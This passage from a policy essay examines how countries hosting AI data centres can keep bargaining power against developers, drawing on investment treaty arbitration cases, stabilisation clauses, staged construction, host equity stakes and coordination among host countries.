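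The Pentagon's pressure fell on Anthropic's sales, so a data centre in Norway would not have brought back any American defence contractors as customers. Foreign sites would have been more useful if Washington had restricted the company's machines at home, though those sites also need American chips. Allied governments could have helped more directly by buying Claude for their own armed forces, which Leicht also recommends. A few such contracts could replace the $200 million, though perhaps not the contractors' business.

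An American court and the quality of its models protected Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, Judge Lin noted that officials kept discussing work with the company on its Mythos model during the dispute. Nobody can know how the government would have treated Anthropic if the company had owned large sites abroad. But retaliation looks more likely than it did when Leicht wrote, because President Trump threatened in November to tax companies that build abroad.

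A host country might get better terms from a developer that is in a dispute with Washington and wants a fallback site. But the deal would also expose the host to that dispute, because US officials who want to punish the company could delay chips for its foreign sites.

### Treaties and arbitration

Investors have long used treaties to protect themselves against the obsolescing bargain. An investment treaty lets a foreign company bring a claim against the host government before an international tribunal instead of relying on local courts. Most treaties require the government to compensate foreign investors for expropriation, treat them fairly, and give them terms no worse than local companies get. Tribunals usually award money rather than order the government to restore a permit.

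Quinn Emanuel draws its lessons for data centres mainly from older industries:

| Dispute | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall and Germany | Brought forward the closure of nuclear plants | €4.3 billion claim, settled for €1.425 billion |
| Windstream and Canada | Ontario halted offshore wind despite a signed contract | C$25.2 million award |
| Bear Creek and Peru | Revoked permission for a silver mine after protests | Tribunal found indirect expropriation |
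| Solar investors and Spain | Replaced the fixed payments it had promised | More than 50 claims; investors won most of those decided |
| Huawei and Sweden | Kept Huawei's equipment out of its 5G network on security grounds | Undecided |

The Spanish cases are the most useful guide, because Spain had invited the investment with generous terms. Tribunals were more willing to side with investors who could point to a promise about a particular plant or tariff than with those who had relied only on a general law. By that reasoning, India's tax holiday may protect a developer less than its legal form suggests, because it is a general law. A written undertaking for a named site would be a stronger basis for a claim. Finland's electricity tax would be hard to challenge, since it applied the general rate and only to future consumption.

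Governments usually pay arbitration awards made against them. A study of awards made under the main arbitration convention up to 2021 found that about 90 per cent of those with a known outcome ended in voluntary payment or a settlement. Spain is an exception. Its unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in one year, and it owed at least $1.3 billion.

Arbitration is slow compared with the life of a chip. Vattenfall's case lasted from 2012 until it settled in 2021, long enough for a data centre to replace its chips twice. Many treaties also make exceptions for national security, and some let the government decide what its security requires. As governments come to treat computing as a strategic asset, they will find it easier to use those exceptions.

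An American developer may have no treaty to use. The United States has never had an investment treaty of this kind with Britain or Norway, for example. The developer could hold the site through a subsidiary in a country that has one with the host country, but Quinn Emanuel warns that it must do so before a dispute is foreseeable, and that some treaties exclude companies with no real business in the country where they are incorporated.

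### Stabilisation clauses and staged building

A developer can also write protection into its contract with the host. In a stabilisation clause, the government promises that certain later changes in the law will not apply to the project, or that it will pay compensation if they do. In the worked example, if the host agreed to refund any special charges on the site above $65 million a year, the most it could collect would fall back to what it could have asked for before construction.

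A clause that freezes all of the host government's rules for twenty years is a bad bargain for the host. If data centres later push up household electricity bills, the government can't respond without paying. A narrower clause could rule out new taxes aimed only at data centres but leave the government free to change its general tax, energy and environmental laws.

Building in stages gives the developer some protection that doesn't depend on legal enforcement. If it plans a gigawatt but builds 100 MW at a time, a host that imposes worse terms on the first stage may lose the other nine. This deters the host only if it values the later stages enough. At Irish levels of business rates and tax on jobs, nine more stages would bring in about €130 million a year, less than the $245 million that the host could in theory take from the first. The developer's threat to stop building is stronger if the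 later stages also bring something the host can't easily buy, such as reserved capacity or access to the best models.

Local partners can also protect a developer, as they protected Kennecott. If a Norwegian pension fund owned part of a data centre in Norway, a punitive tax on it would also hurt Norwegian pensioners.

### How a host can keep its power

A host's bargaining position weakens as the site ages, so it should settle the terms it cares about most, such as reserved capacity or model access, before construction, while the developer is in a hurry. Eden and colleagues cite a study of Mexico's car industry in which the government was strongest when foreign companies wanted to enter the market, and the companies gained power once local suppliers depended on them.

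The host can also release land and power in stages, so that a developer must keep its promises about one 100 MW stage before it gets the next. If the host permits the full gigawatt at the start, it has no more land or power to withhold when the developer breaks a promise.

Owning shares in the project gives the host part of the profit, and perhaps a seat on the board and better information about what the site earns. It also reassures the developer, because the government gains less from imposing new charges. If the government owns 20 per cent of the project, a new charge of $100 million takes $20 million from its own stake, so it gains only $80 million. But shares in the company that owns the building give the host no control over the models, and may not cover the chips if somebody else owns them.

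### Competition among hosts

The bargaining power of a host acting alone depends on what other hosts offer. Suppose Finland and Canada could each open a site a year before any other country. If they compete, each will undercut the other until the developer pays almost nothing for the extra speed. If they agree on a minimum charge of $0.4 billion, the developer will still pay it, because going elsewhere would cost it $0.55 billion. But either government could win the whole project by secretly offering to charge $0.3 billion.

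Within the EU, state aid rules already limit how far member states can outbid one another with subsidies. No such rules apply across the EU, Canada and Japan. Hosts could also agree not to accept work that a developer moves out of a country it is in dispute with. That would make leaving more expensive for the developer and so strengthen each host's bargaining position after construction as well as before.

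Developers can always build in the United States, which limits what an agreement among democratic host countries can achieve. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, only the UAE is faster than the United States, so a group of democracies could currently demand little in return for speed. An agreement among them would be worth much more if American projects slowed by a year.

Hosts would also have to share the proceeds. Leicht suggests starting with Canada and a broad group of European countries, and wants them to share both the investment costs and the tax revenue. He admits this will be difficult because data centres and the businesses around them tend to cluster in a few places. Canada would have little reason to hold out for a minimum charge if the data centres and their revenue always went to Finland.
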